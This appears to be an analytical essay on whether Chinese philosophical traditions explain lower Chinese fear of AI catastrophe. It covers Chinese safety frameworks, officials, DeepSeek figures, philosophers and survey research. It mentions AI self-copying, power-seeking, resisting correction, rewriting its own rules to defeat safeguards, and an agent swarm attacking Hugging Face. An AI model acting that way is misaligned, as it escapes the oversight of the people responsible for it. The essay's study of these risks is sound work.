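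Xi was more explicit when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official translation that MIRI quotes, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He then repeated his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time to keep AI "always under human control". The near-identical list suggests a settled policy more than a sudden alarm, but the explicit reference to loss of control is more important.

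Two specialists on Chinese technology left that conference with different impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls Xi's comments on safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Triolo says that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, has usually meant public order and social stability, but he thinks its meaning is starting to widen. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to contacts close to the regulators, heard that in practice the word still means security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed with Chinese authorities, and that proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI had a better chance.

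The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin describes what regulators spend their time on and Triolo describes what Xi has begun to say. Regulators can take a while to act on what a leader says, and sometimes they never do. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Xi repeated the message around the time of his September summit with Donald Trump, telling him that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

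### Three versions of the safety framework

Xi's phrases are short and general, but officials and experts give more detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a version every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treat the framework as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers think. The committee drafts the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

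| Version | Loss of control | Self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Not part of the scenario |
| 2.0 (15 September 2025) | AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle | A sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence comes first |
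| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | The principle remains, and a long appendix covers the risks of AI agents | AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and may outrun human foresight and control |

AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the wording of the first two versions of the framework. In 2024 the committee wrote only that it could not rule out such a future. A year later it wrote that this might begin with an unexpected leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. Nothing else in the official material comes as close to warning of extinction, though a commentary carries less authority than the framework itself. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that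 the committee's framework explicitly called for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has already shown a tendency to accelerate itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. The committee had previously written about this in the future tense. The preface adds that whether the technology will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance". Two days earlier, Amodei had given almost the same reason for slowing down. The committee could hardly have written and cleared a bilingual document of some 130 pages in that time, so its drafters must have reached the point independently. TC260 released the framework on the same day that the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering.

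Thorbecke thinks the committee published an English text to reach Western readers. That is probably true, but the practice was not new in 2026, since TC260 also published its own English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). More importantly, the sentence about recursive improvement is also in the Chinese preface.

The framework is still weak evidence of what Chinese officials fear most. It is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), described it as a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. Version 3.0 lists risks over about eleven pages, more than half of which deal with how people apply AI. In the passage that introduces its safety principles, the committee also calls promoting innovation and development the "first task".

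"Loss of control" can also mean something quite modest in these documents. In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The term would presumably cover an agent that deletes the wrong files. A simple count of how often the phrase occurs in Chinese policy will therefore overstate the fear of catastrophe.

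### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 appeared. According to Thorbecke's Straits Times column, Chen's greatest concern was social stability, which he thought deepfakes, foreign influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could undermine. He ranked cyberthreats second, especially the theft of sensitive and personal data, and did not mention extinction.

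According to AsiaOne, one danger Chen named was that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, both American, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In this warning, AI is a weapon that works as its owners intend, whereas TC260 described nearly the opposite case, in which AI acts for itself.

Neither the framework nor Chen's essay settles what Beijing believes, though critics of the cultural explanations sometimes quote the framework as if it did, and their opponents can quote Chen in the same way. The framework is a technical committee's attempt to list everything that might go wrong, and Chen's essay mainly reflects his ministry's priorities. But Chen is much more powerful than the committee, and he published in the same week as Anthropic's warnings, so he had an obvious occasion to mention extinction if the leadership considered it urgent. His silence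 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the people who run China's security services rank loss of control well below sabotage and disorder.

### Liang Wenfeng and other people in companies

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, seldom speaks in public. In July 2026 a transcript began to circulate of a meeting he was said to have held with investors on 20 May. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic (Feng 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). The business site Huxiu published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) ("A record of Liang Wenfeng's talk, from a WeChat group"), warning that software had transcribed the recording, AI had tidied the result and the speakers were not identified.

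If the transcript is genuine, Liang puts AGI ahead of profit. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) adds that he is likely to keep even the company's best models open-source, so that others can download and alter them. A company cannot recall a model released this way, even if it later proves dangerous.

Liang repeatedly used the word "restraint", by which he meant low prices, open models and not trying to seize all the profits of an industry that might one day make up a tenth of human GDP. He did not mean a slowdown, and he argued that this restraint made DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI. Feng suggests that the transcript spread so widely because Chinese culture traditionally values humility and discipline. That may be right, but Liang cites Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, when he explains why a company needs a vision.

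Huxiu's summary also gives Liang's technical plan. DeepSeek is working on agents and will turn next to continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after release. The later stages are a "singularity" at which models improve themselves, and then robots. Recursive self-improvement, which made Amodei want to slow down and led TC260 to urge vigilance, is a milestone in this plan. None of the summary's five headings concerns danger to the public.

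Liang's apparent silence about catastrophe when talking to investors is weak evidence of his private beliefs, because a founder has little reason to raise the subject with them. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic did warn of "existential" dangers in its share prospectus, though companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Liang did co-author a recent DeepSeek paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy".

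The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu was much gloomier in his blog post of 14 September. *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* ("Chinese DeepSeek developer: Anthropic dominating AI is like Hitler getting the atomic bomb first") (박, 2026) quotes his remark that humanity has never hesitated to destroy itself. Liu blamed people and companies, above all Anthropic. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. He said the next day that it was his personal opinion, so his pessimism can't be attributed to DeepSeek.

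Graylin's conversations in Shanghai suggest that other Chinese laboratories are closer to Liang's position than to Liu's. Developers there generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules and largely did not prioritize loss of control, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Developers also tended to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a godlike mind. Someone with that definition can believe that AGI is near without seeing it as a threat to the human species. Huawei's Eric Xu has raised the possibility that others may not have encountered the problem yet.

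### How much this evidence refutes

Yao, Zhang and Zeng have said or signed things as alarming as most Western warnings, and they come from the same traditions as the other people that cultural explanations describe. Their example is enough to refute the sweeping claim, made in some of these explanations, that people formed by Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas do not find it plausible that machines would turn on humanity.

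A defender of the cultural explanation might answer that these men learned to worry in the West. Yao taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua, and Zhang spent much of his career at Microsoft. This answer fits Zeng less well, since he earned his doctorate in Beijing and has been the most outspoken of the three, though he too spends a lot of time in international bodies. It also weakens the cultural explanation, because if some years abroad or reading papers in English can cancel the effect of a tradition, then exposure to the arguments matters more than the tradition.

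Tradition could still make concern about AI catastrophe rarer without preventing it. Suppose China has 10,000 AI researchers, and tradition cuts the share who fear catastrophe from 40% to 20%. That would be a very large cultural effect, but 2,000 researchers would still be worried, far more than have signed any of the statements. Testing this claim would therefore require a survey of ordinary researchers in several countries, not lists of signatories.

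The official texts have a different weakness, because officials may have adopted the language of an international debate without sharing the fear behind it. Two of the dangers in the 2024 framework, AI copying itself and seeking power, had appeared among the Beijing red lines six months earlier. But TC260 kept the subject in two further editions and developed it each time, which suggests more than politeness. It is fair to conclude that the Chinese state accepts loss of control as a risk but does not rank it near the top.

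Cultural explanations might still account for the order of that list, but the evidence so far points more to a government preoccupied with stability and foreign threats, and to experts who think dangerous AI is a long way off. Xi's speech in Shanghai also poses a small problem for the harmony explanation, because he wanted machines always to be under human control. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) lists four questions that he put to the conference in the same speech. The first, how humans can get along with thinking machines, sounds on its own like a search for AI's place in a balanced order.

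## Does Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist thought make AI seem less threatening?

Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought all contain ideas that could make a powerful machine seem less alien. They give much less reason to expect people to survive such a machine, and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang has used one of their classics to argue that nobody should build one.

Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation, makes the most developed case for a calming effect. From late 2017 the centre held workshops where Chinese philosophers and AI scientists discussed what makes people human and which values a machine should have. Song edited the resulting book, which appeared in Chinese in March 2020 with contributions from 17 thinkers, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial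 Intelligence* condenses the argument for English-speaking readers into three ideas that she thinks help explain why China has panicked less than the West about existential risk: non-anthropocentrism, acceptance of change, and self-cultivation.

Song hedges the link to attitudes with "probably" and "perhaps", and offers no survey or interviews to support it. She also broadens her claim about who is less alarmed, from "some Chinese philosophers" in the subtitle to "the Chinese" by the end of the second idea.

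An idea can calm people about AI catastrophe by making it seem less likely or less bad. It helps to ask which effect each of Song's ideas would have.

### Heaven, earth and man

Non-anthropocentrism is the view that humans do not stand above or apart from the rest of the world. Song traces it to the triad of heaven, earth and man in the *Book of Changes* (*I Ching*), an ancient divination manual to which later scholars added philosophical commentaries. In this triad, people live between heaven and earth, learn from the patterns of nature, such as the seasons, and help heaven and earth to flourish.

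Daoists take the unity further. Laozi taught that people model themselves on the earth, the earth on heaven, and heaven on the dao, the "way" that runs through everything. Zhuangzi held that the universe and man were one. Buddhism, which reached China from India around the middle of the Han dynasty, gives human beings even less priority. Buddhists regard people as one of many kinds of sentient being, all of which share the Buddha's nature.

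Song argues that people have always lived alongside beings that surpass them in some ways, and that in Daoism, which has many immortals, a digital mind could be one more "super-being". Song also concludes that if the moral order already includes more than humans, it may have room for machines. The Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations* reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI as a companion or friend, an idea that Song developed in a later chapter called "Universal Camaraderie".

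The appeal to these traditions works best as an answer to wounded pride. Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* lists the contents of the English edition of Song's book, which include a chapter by the philosopher Li Chenyang on "the end of humanity". Li argues that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each took away something that people thought made them special, and that AI is now taking away the last of these, intelligence. He thinks we should welcome this, because we were never what we thought we were. A Daoist may not feel the humiliation that a cleverer machine will cause anyone who believes humans own the top place in the universe.

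But Li says plainly that the end he has in mind is the loss of a special status, and that the biological species would survive. An AI catastrophe would threaten the species itself, and people who accept that AI will be more intelligent than they are still have good reason to fear being killed by it. Li also wants advanced AI to have human benefit as its primary goal, with rules to enforce this, which suggests he isn't sure that machines would be friendly.

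Even if Buddhism ranks humans no higher than other sentient beings, the death of eight billion of them would be terrible, because Buddhists undertake not to kill any sentient being. The immortals of Daoist lore are a poor comparison for AI, because many of them were once people who reached that state through long discipline, whereas an AI gets its powers from a training run. People who believe in powerful spirits are still wary of some of them, which is why Daoist priests perform exorcisms.

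The classics are also probably less modest about humanity than Song suggests. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, called humans the most precious things under heaven. He argued that people make use of oxen and horses, though oxen are stronger and horses faster, because people can form communities and animals cannot. If machines can organise too, as the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents suggests, then by Xunzi's reasoning AI that is stronger than us might well put us to use.

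At least one Chinese philosopher has reacted to AI with the fear that the triad is meant to prevent. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of post-Anthropocene civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), Wang (2023), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked whether a conscious AI might push humans off their throne and take it. Wang noted that humans call themselves "the spirit of all things", the only conscious animal between heaven and earth. The phrase goes back to the *Book of Documents*, another Confucian classic.

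Song herself points out that AI is not a natural development, and that respect for nature may therefore require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang likewise argue that people should not do everything that technology makes possible, and they cite traditional maxims such as "steer technique by the Way" and "follow nature" as protection against the risks of AI. The triad can thus support restraint in developing AI at least as easily as calm about it.

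### Harmony with a stronger being

Writers who connect Chinese thought with calm about AI usually have harmony (*he*) in mind as well. In the classical texts, harmony is a relation between things that differ. In the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle from about the fourth century BC, a duke praises a courtier for being in harmony with him, and the statesman Yan Ying replies that the man merely agrees with everything the duke says. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup that a cook makes from water, vinegar, salt, plums and fish, adding what is lacking and reducing what is too strong. Mere agreement, he says, is like seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat.

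Harmony in this sense doesn't require equality. Yan Ying was talking about a ruler and his ministers, and Confucians have long applied the idea to unequal pairs such as parents and children. So a being much stronger than us could in principle live in harmony with us, and a Confucian might find this easier to imagine than someone who thinks free people must never have a superior.

Confucian ethics also calls for different degrees of moral concern. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, taught people to be affectionate to their parents, humane to other people and sparing with things. Li thinks this lets Confucians treat an AI as a moral being without treating it as an equal. That may well make them friendlier to machines, but it doesn't address the fear of catastrophe, which is about how AI will treat people.

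Yan Ying's idea of harmony also requires a good minister to point out what is wrong with a plan the ruler approves, which improves the ruler's decision. Harmony between unequals therefore depends on the weaker party being able to correct the stronger. Losing control of AI would take away that ability, so by Yan Ying's standard it would also end harmony. The recipe also leaves open who adjusts the balance. If the AI does, people are no longer in charge and are among the things it adjusts.

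Harmony is a good description of what a safe future with powerful AI might look like, but it gives no reason to expect that future. A person could sincerely hold harmony as an ideal and still be terrified that AI will make it impossible.

### The *Book of Changes* and acceptance of change

Second, Song argues that Chinese culture is unusually comfortable with change and uncertainty. The *Book of Changes* describes the universe as constantly changing, which Song contrasts with the European idea of static "being". Zhuangzi taught people to adapt and avoid rigidity, and Buddhists hold that everything we perceive is impermanent and in some sense an illusion. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." Wilhelm thought people can plant the seed of a new situation even at the worst moment.

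People who see upheaval as normal may well adapt faster to a new technology, and this could explain some of the enthusiasm in Chinese polls. But Zilan Qian traces this readiness to adapt to the layoffs of the 1990s, which many of these people went through themselves.

Wilhelm's advice assumes that someone is left to plant the seed, which would not be true after extinction. A tradition that teaches people to endure floods, wars and the fall of dynasties also draws on experience of disasters that always left survivors. A Buddhist who truly regards the world as an illusion might be calm even about extinction, but would be equally calm about nuclear war. The students at Tsinghua and Peking universities ranked nuclear war as a likelier cause of extinction than AI, which suggests that they did not regard every danger with the same indifference.

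The *Book of Changes* is also partly about danger. People consulted it to learn what might go wrong and act in time, and Song herself stresses its teaching that people should anticipate and manage change. One of its commentaries advises the superior man not to forget danger when he is safe, or ruin when he is secure. Anyone who applied this advice to AI would prepare for loss of control now, while the systems are still weak.

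China's government is a poor example of ease with uncertainty. The minister of state security ranked social stability first among his concerns about AI, and officials have tried for decades to prevent sudden change. Song could rightly reply that rulers and philosophers often differ, but she would then need to say whether ordinary people think more like the rulers or the philosophers.

### Self-cultivation, of people and machines

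All three traditions ask people to examine and restrain themselves in the hope of becoming wise or enlightened. Confucianism starts with the individual and works outward, so a good society depends on good people. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers apply this to AI and think humans may be "the crux of the problem", because people who are not ethically responsible will not create morally sound machines.

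This view doesn't seem very reassuring, because if safety depends on human virtue, anyone who doubts human virtue has a reason to be afraid. Song ends her essay by calling on people to give up zero-sum competition, the pursuit of maximum wealth and unbridled individualism, but few readers in September 2026 would have expected the AI companies to do so. Virtue also doesn't solve the technical problem of alignment, so even virtuous developers could build a dangerous AI by accident.

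Some writers apply the idea to AI itself. Developers currently teach AI models human preferences by rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Superintelligence development*, an opinion article in Macau Post Daily, argues that this method will probably fail with superintelligence, and that ideally an AI would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own. The article still calls for slow development.

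Confucians have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether morality grows from within. Mencius said that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and he compared this feeling to a sprout that people can cultivate. Xunzi thought that people's natural tendencies were bad and that people became good only through rules and training. A follower of Mencius might hope to grow a kind AI if its builders could somehow give it the sprout. A follower of Xunzi would expect an untrained AI to behave badly and would want strict rules from the start. We therefore can't predict which view a programmer would hold just from knowing that they are Confucian.

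Zhao Tingyang opposes giving a superintelligence either a human moral code or human emotions. In his view, an AI with free will would treat a moral code that benefited only humans as a kind of virus and delete it. He thinks giving it human emotions would be worse, since people are already the most dangerous creatures on Earth, and desire and emotion make cruelty possible. This very pessimistic argument leads him to a Daoist ideal. If a superintelligence does appear, he hopes it will have no desires at all, like the mind Zhuangzi described when he wrote of having lost himself.

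### What Song concedes

Song's essay also contains three observations that count against her explanation, and she deserves credit for including them.

Many Chinese philosophers share Western worries about free will, manipulation and the loss of meaning, and Confucian scholars, whose main concern is the family, seem to be the most alarmed. Confucians regard caring for elderly parents as one of the main ways a person becomes good, so a robot that takes over the care may leave the parent comfortable but the child morally worse off. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, the political theorist Bell (2026) suggests making care robots ugly so that old people don't become attached to them. He thinks Confucians would welcome such robots if they left families more time together, and would accept AI teachers only where human ones were unavailable. The essay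 doesn't mention extinction. Confucian thought thus seems to direct attention to the family more than it reduces fear overall. Because people have limited time for worrying, this could make extinction a less common concern, though for a different reason from the one Song gives.

Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will surpass human intelligence. This would explain their calm without reference to Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist thought.

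*Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, published in a Chinese philosophy journal, argues that robots lack self-awareness and cannot be ethical subjects, so humans bear full responsibility for what robots do. In May 2026 the philosopher Zhou Guoping told a forum in Shenzhen that AI was a tool that could never replace human value (Zhou 2026, *Forum*). Many Western philosophers hold similar views. Doubt about machine intelligence can also fade quickly as machines improve, whereas calm based on the unity of all things should last however capable they become.

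Song's most damaging concession is that human-centred thinking has softened somewhat in developed countries but is "still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China". If so, the non-anthropocentric outlook that supposedly keeps Chinese people calm about AI is weak in China. Taken literally, her account might predict more alarm there than in the West. She could answer that an inherited outlook still shapes people's instincts after they have stopped acting on it, but she would need evidence about people to show this.

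### Philosophers who do fear AI

Zhao, who works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took superintelligence seriously before most of the world did. Ding's *The Bostrom of China* introduced one of his essays to English-speaking readers by comparing him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the danger in the West. Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk and thinks the danger comes from self-awareness, because a self-aware AI could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them. He is not worried by machines that only outperform people, since every useful machine does that. Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, adds that a self-aware AI might invent its own universal language and use it to redefine every other program.

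Zhao's case for limiting technology rests on *shengsheng*, an idea from the *Book of Changes* that means roughly the continued flourishing of life. The ancient inventions praised in the book, such as fishing nets, ploughs and boats, all helped people to secure a future. Zhao sees securing a future as both the purpose of technology and its limit, so he thinks people should not develop anything that could destroy the species or civilisation. Song found reasons in the same book to be calm about AI.

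Zhao also proposes safeguards, including giving humans and AI nearly unlimited energy so that they never compete for it, and designing AI so that any attempt to alter its own program triggers its destruction. He admits that a clever enough system might defeat the trigger, and concludes that only a ban on self-reflective, all-powerful AI would be completely safe. To enforce such a ban, he wants a world political system based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". He illustrates the danger with the Monkey King from the novel *Journey to the West*, who remained dangerous even after the gods imprisoned him, and became safe only when he became a Buddha.

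The Anthropic researchers' fear doesn't depend on self-awareness, because a system could resist correction without being conscious, so Zhao's confidence that ordinary AI poses no threat may be misplaced. But he has not become more relaxed with time. When he recommended a colleague's book in 2026, he warned that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

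The colleague, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University, uses harmony-oriented ideas but also fears catastrophe. He thinks the greatest threat is an AI that follows its own logic without malice, and that even one with the right values could cause a "civilizational reset" by carrying out human goals without limit. Besides technical work, he proposes a compact of mutual benefit between humans and superintelligence. In an earlier article, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang wrote that philosophers, social scientists and scientists had each developed their own concepts of the danger.

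Zeng Yi combines the two most directly. His chapter in the Chinese edition of Song's book is called "Building a Harmonious Society of Humans and Artificial Intelligence", yet he also warned the UN Security Council about superintelligence. In an interview with Shen (2023) of the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, he said that AI might pose a more urgent challenge than climate change, and that a six-month pause would be too short to prepare for the risks. For Zeng, people have to build harmony and may fail. The English edition of the book omits his chapter and one by the philosopher He Huaihong, who proposed thinking about AI as if we were back in the Axial Age, the era of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates.

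Optimistic Chinese philosophers don't always base their optimism on harmony. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), Han Shuifa of Peking University acknowledged that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. He was hopeful because he expected people to raise their own intelligence as they improved their machines. This is nearly the opposite of Song's first idea, since it puts human powers at the centre.

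These thinkers' views don't show what most Chinese philosophers believe, and Song never claimed that every Chinese philosopher was calm. But Zhao and Zeng both contributed to the book behind her argument, so their alarm is hard to treat as marginal. Chinese philosophers were also writing about the problem well before ChatGPT. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China"; Hou, 2022), a survey of work from July 2017 to January 2021, devotes part of its discussion to the dangers of future AI that can act as a subject in its own right.

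### Harmony in official AI principles

The modern word for harmony, *hexie*, appears in several Chinese statements of AI ethics. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 include "harmony and cooperation". That year's national governance principles include "harmony and friendliness", which the science ministry's ethical norms repeated in 2021. Foreign readers could easily take this wording as proof that Confucian thought guides Chinese policy.

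The principles are fairly ordinary, and many Western companies could have signed them. Under "harmony and cooperation", the Beijing text calls for people to work together on governance, from universities up to international bodies. The national text says that AI should safeguard the security of society, respect human rights and avoid misuse. Neither passage says that humans and superior machines will naturally find a balance.

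*Hexie* also has a recent political history. Hu Jintao, who led China before Xi Jinping, made the "harmonious society" a party slogan in the mid-2000s, when inequality and local protests worried the leadership. Internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" deleted posts. Yan Ying had praised ministers who contradict the ruler, so the slogan in practice was closer to the uniformity he criticised, which he compared to seasoning water with water.

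The official use of "harmony" fits this history. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI calls for disruptive breakthroughs and for using the technology to promote social stability. These aims are in tension, and "harmony" is a convenient name for achieving both. The government has also used AI to help profile and detain Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which is difficult to reconcile with any version of harmony that includes respect for difference. The principles are good evidence that officials value order and like traditional vocabulary, but they do little to show that it makes officials fear AI less.

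Philosophers also use the vocabulary of harmony loosely. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma argue that a "harmonious society" of humans and AI is possible, but they base the argument on evolutionary theory and game theory. A researcher who classified Chinese papers as traditional thought because they contained the word *hexie* ("harmony") would misclassify this one.

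### Bolder versions of the argument

Popular writers tend to drop Song's hedges. In Asia Times, Jan Krikke contrasts "mostly Western" calls for a ban on superintelligence with a Chinese tradition that has long seen intelligence as part of nature and technology as "an extension of human order". Krikke concludes that the Chinese state therefore treats AI as an instrument of harmony and efficiency. But Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the call for a ban that prompted the article, and a state could want efficient government without being influenced by traditional philosophy.

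Krikke's second explanation, that Chinese calm reflects trust in institutions' ability to steer technology as they steered industrialisation, is more plausible. But this is a claim about politics and recent experience, and someone raised in any tradition could have such trust. He also quotes the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming, who called humanity the "self-conscious agent" of the transformation of heaven and earth. That gives people a grand position in the universe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese thought is calming because it gives them a modest one.

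The Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t* accepts Qian's account of the layoffs but asks why AI never sets off "a deeper fear beyond unemployment", which Qian leaves unexplained. "Never" is too strong, since a minority of the students in the 2024 survey had that fear. The essay also says that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings of existential danger have rarely led to serious discussion among the Chinese public or in industry. This may be roughly right about industry, judging by what Alvin Wang Graylin heard in Shanghai.

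### From the texts to the people

Even a correct reading of Zhuangzi would not show that anyone at DeepSeek thinks as he did. In the words attributed to them, Liu Shengyu and Liang Wenfeng drew on a video game and Jack Welch instead. This doesn't refute Song, since people can absorb a tradition without quoting it, but a defender of her explanation has to find some trace of the influence.

The best test would compare people within China. If these traditions make AI seem less threatening, practising Buddhists and Daoists, or people who have studied the classics seriously, should fear AI catastrophe less than other Chinese people of the same age, education and income. Researchers would also have to ask whether respondents expect AI to surpass humans, because some may be calm only because they doubt it will. If devout and secular engineers in Shenzhen were equally calm, the traditions would probably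 not be the cause.

Researchers could also test this explanation by comparing age groups. The Communist Party attacked Confucius in a national campaign in 1973 and 1974, and the state has since brought him back into favour. People who were at school during the campaign should on average have absorbed less Confucian teaching there than people who went to school after the revival. If that teaching makes people less worried about AI, the older group should be more worried, once researchers allow for other differences between the groups. However, families may have passed on what schools condemned, which would make the result less clear.

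Interviewers could also ask people to explain their answers before mentioning philosophy. People who say that AI is one more being in a shared world are reasoning as Song suggests, unlike those who say that the government will switch it off or that the technology is overrated. In a related approach, psychologists have measured whether people see themselves as connected to their surroundings and then asked what they want from AI.

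## Have psychologists found cultural differences in how people relate to AI?

Psychologists have found that Chinese respondents want more connection with everyday AI than white Americans do, and give somewhat less weight to controlling it. It is much less clear whether this difference is related to fear of catastrophe, because hardly any of the researchers asked about that.

### Independent and interdependent cultural models

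A cultural model is a picture, shared to varying degrees within a culture, of what a person is and how people relate to their surroundings. Psychologists often contrast an independent model with an interdependent one. In the independent model, people are separate from the world around them, act on their own goals and feelings, and change that world to suit themselves. In the interdependent model, people are connected to others and to their physical surroundings, and they pay attention and adjust to both.

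Most people probably think in both ways at times, so the claim that China is more interdependent is about averages. Those averages also vary within China. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people in historically rice-farming regions still think differently from people in wheat-farming regions.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, proposed that people apply these models to machines. Someone with an independent model would want AI to be a tool that acts only on instructions. Someone with an interdependent model already expects their surroundings to influence them, so an AI with initiative and feelings would seem less out of place.

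Ge and colleagues first ran a pilot survey to check that the groups had different models. They drew seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows sized to show which influenced the other more. Respondents chose the picture closest to their ideal, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). "Environment" covered physical objects, other people, social norms and ideas.

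The final sample, which excluded people who failed attention checks, had 121 Chinese, 121 African American and 131 European American respondents. The Chinese averaged 3.62, the African Americans 4.20 and the European Americans 4.47. All three averages are within half a point of the middle of the scale, so these are hardly opposite worldviews. Group membership accounted for about 7% of the variation in answers. A randomly chosen Chinese respondent would lean further towards the environment than a randomly chosen European American about two times in three.

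### What respondents wanted from AI

For the main study, Ge and colleagues recruited new participants. After exclusions, the sample had 116 Chinese, 105 African American and 127 European American participants. Each read about one imagined future AI, which might manage a home or someone's well-being, help a team or a student, protect wildlife, or find faults on an assembly line. They then rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel a connection with it. They also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active version of their ideal AI.

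| Question | Chinese | African American | European American | Variation linked to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 | 17% |
| Chose the more active AI (average of nine choices) | 68% | 36% | 24% | 33% |

The difference in control matters most to the question of catastrophe, but it is the smallest of the three. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale, as Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) also notes. They rated control and connection about equally, whereas European Americans rated control far higher than connection. So it would be more accurate to say that the Chinese respondents wanted connection as well as control than that they were willing to give up control.

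The results for the nine choices are more striking. Autonomy appealed to 76% of the Chinese respondents and 28% of the European Americans, and feelings and emotions to 82% and 24%. An AI that interacts with people on its own terms was preferred by 52% of the Chinese respondents and 20% of the European Americans. Taken literally, that preference comes close to welcoming a loss of control. But several of the active options also describe a more advanced machine, so people who are enthusiastic about AI might choose them however they view the self. Chinese respondents are also more enthusiastic about AI in opinion polls, so the nine choices may partly measure the same optimism.

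The samples also differed in ways unrelated to culture. The Chinese respondents were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% were men, compared with 46%. Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, which reduced the gap in control only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44 points. They acknowledge that they did not measure other possible causes, such as tolerance of ambiguity or fear of losing one's job to AI.

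### Did cultural models cause the difference?

Ge and colleagues showed that Chinese and European American respondents differ in their cultural models and in what they want from AI, but not that the first difference causes the second. They used the arrow pictures only in the pilot and asked about AI only in the main study, so they could not check whether the people who chose the more interdependent pictures also wanted connection. The same two results would appear if, say, Chinese respondents' experiences with technology had been better.

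The researchers ran one mediation analysis, a statistical check on whether a third factor could account for the link between two others. In it, the ratings of control and connection accounted for a little under half of the Chinese preference for more active AI. But people gave all these opinions about AI in the same sitting, so the analysis cannot show which came first. Someone may want connection because they already imagine AI as lively and emotional.

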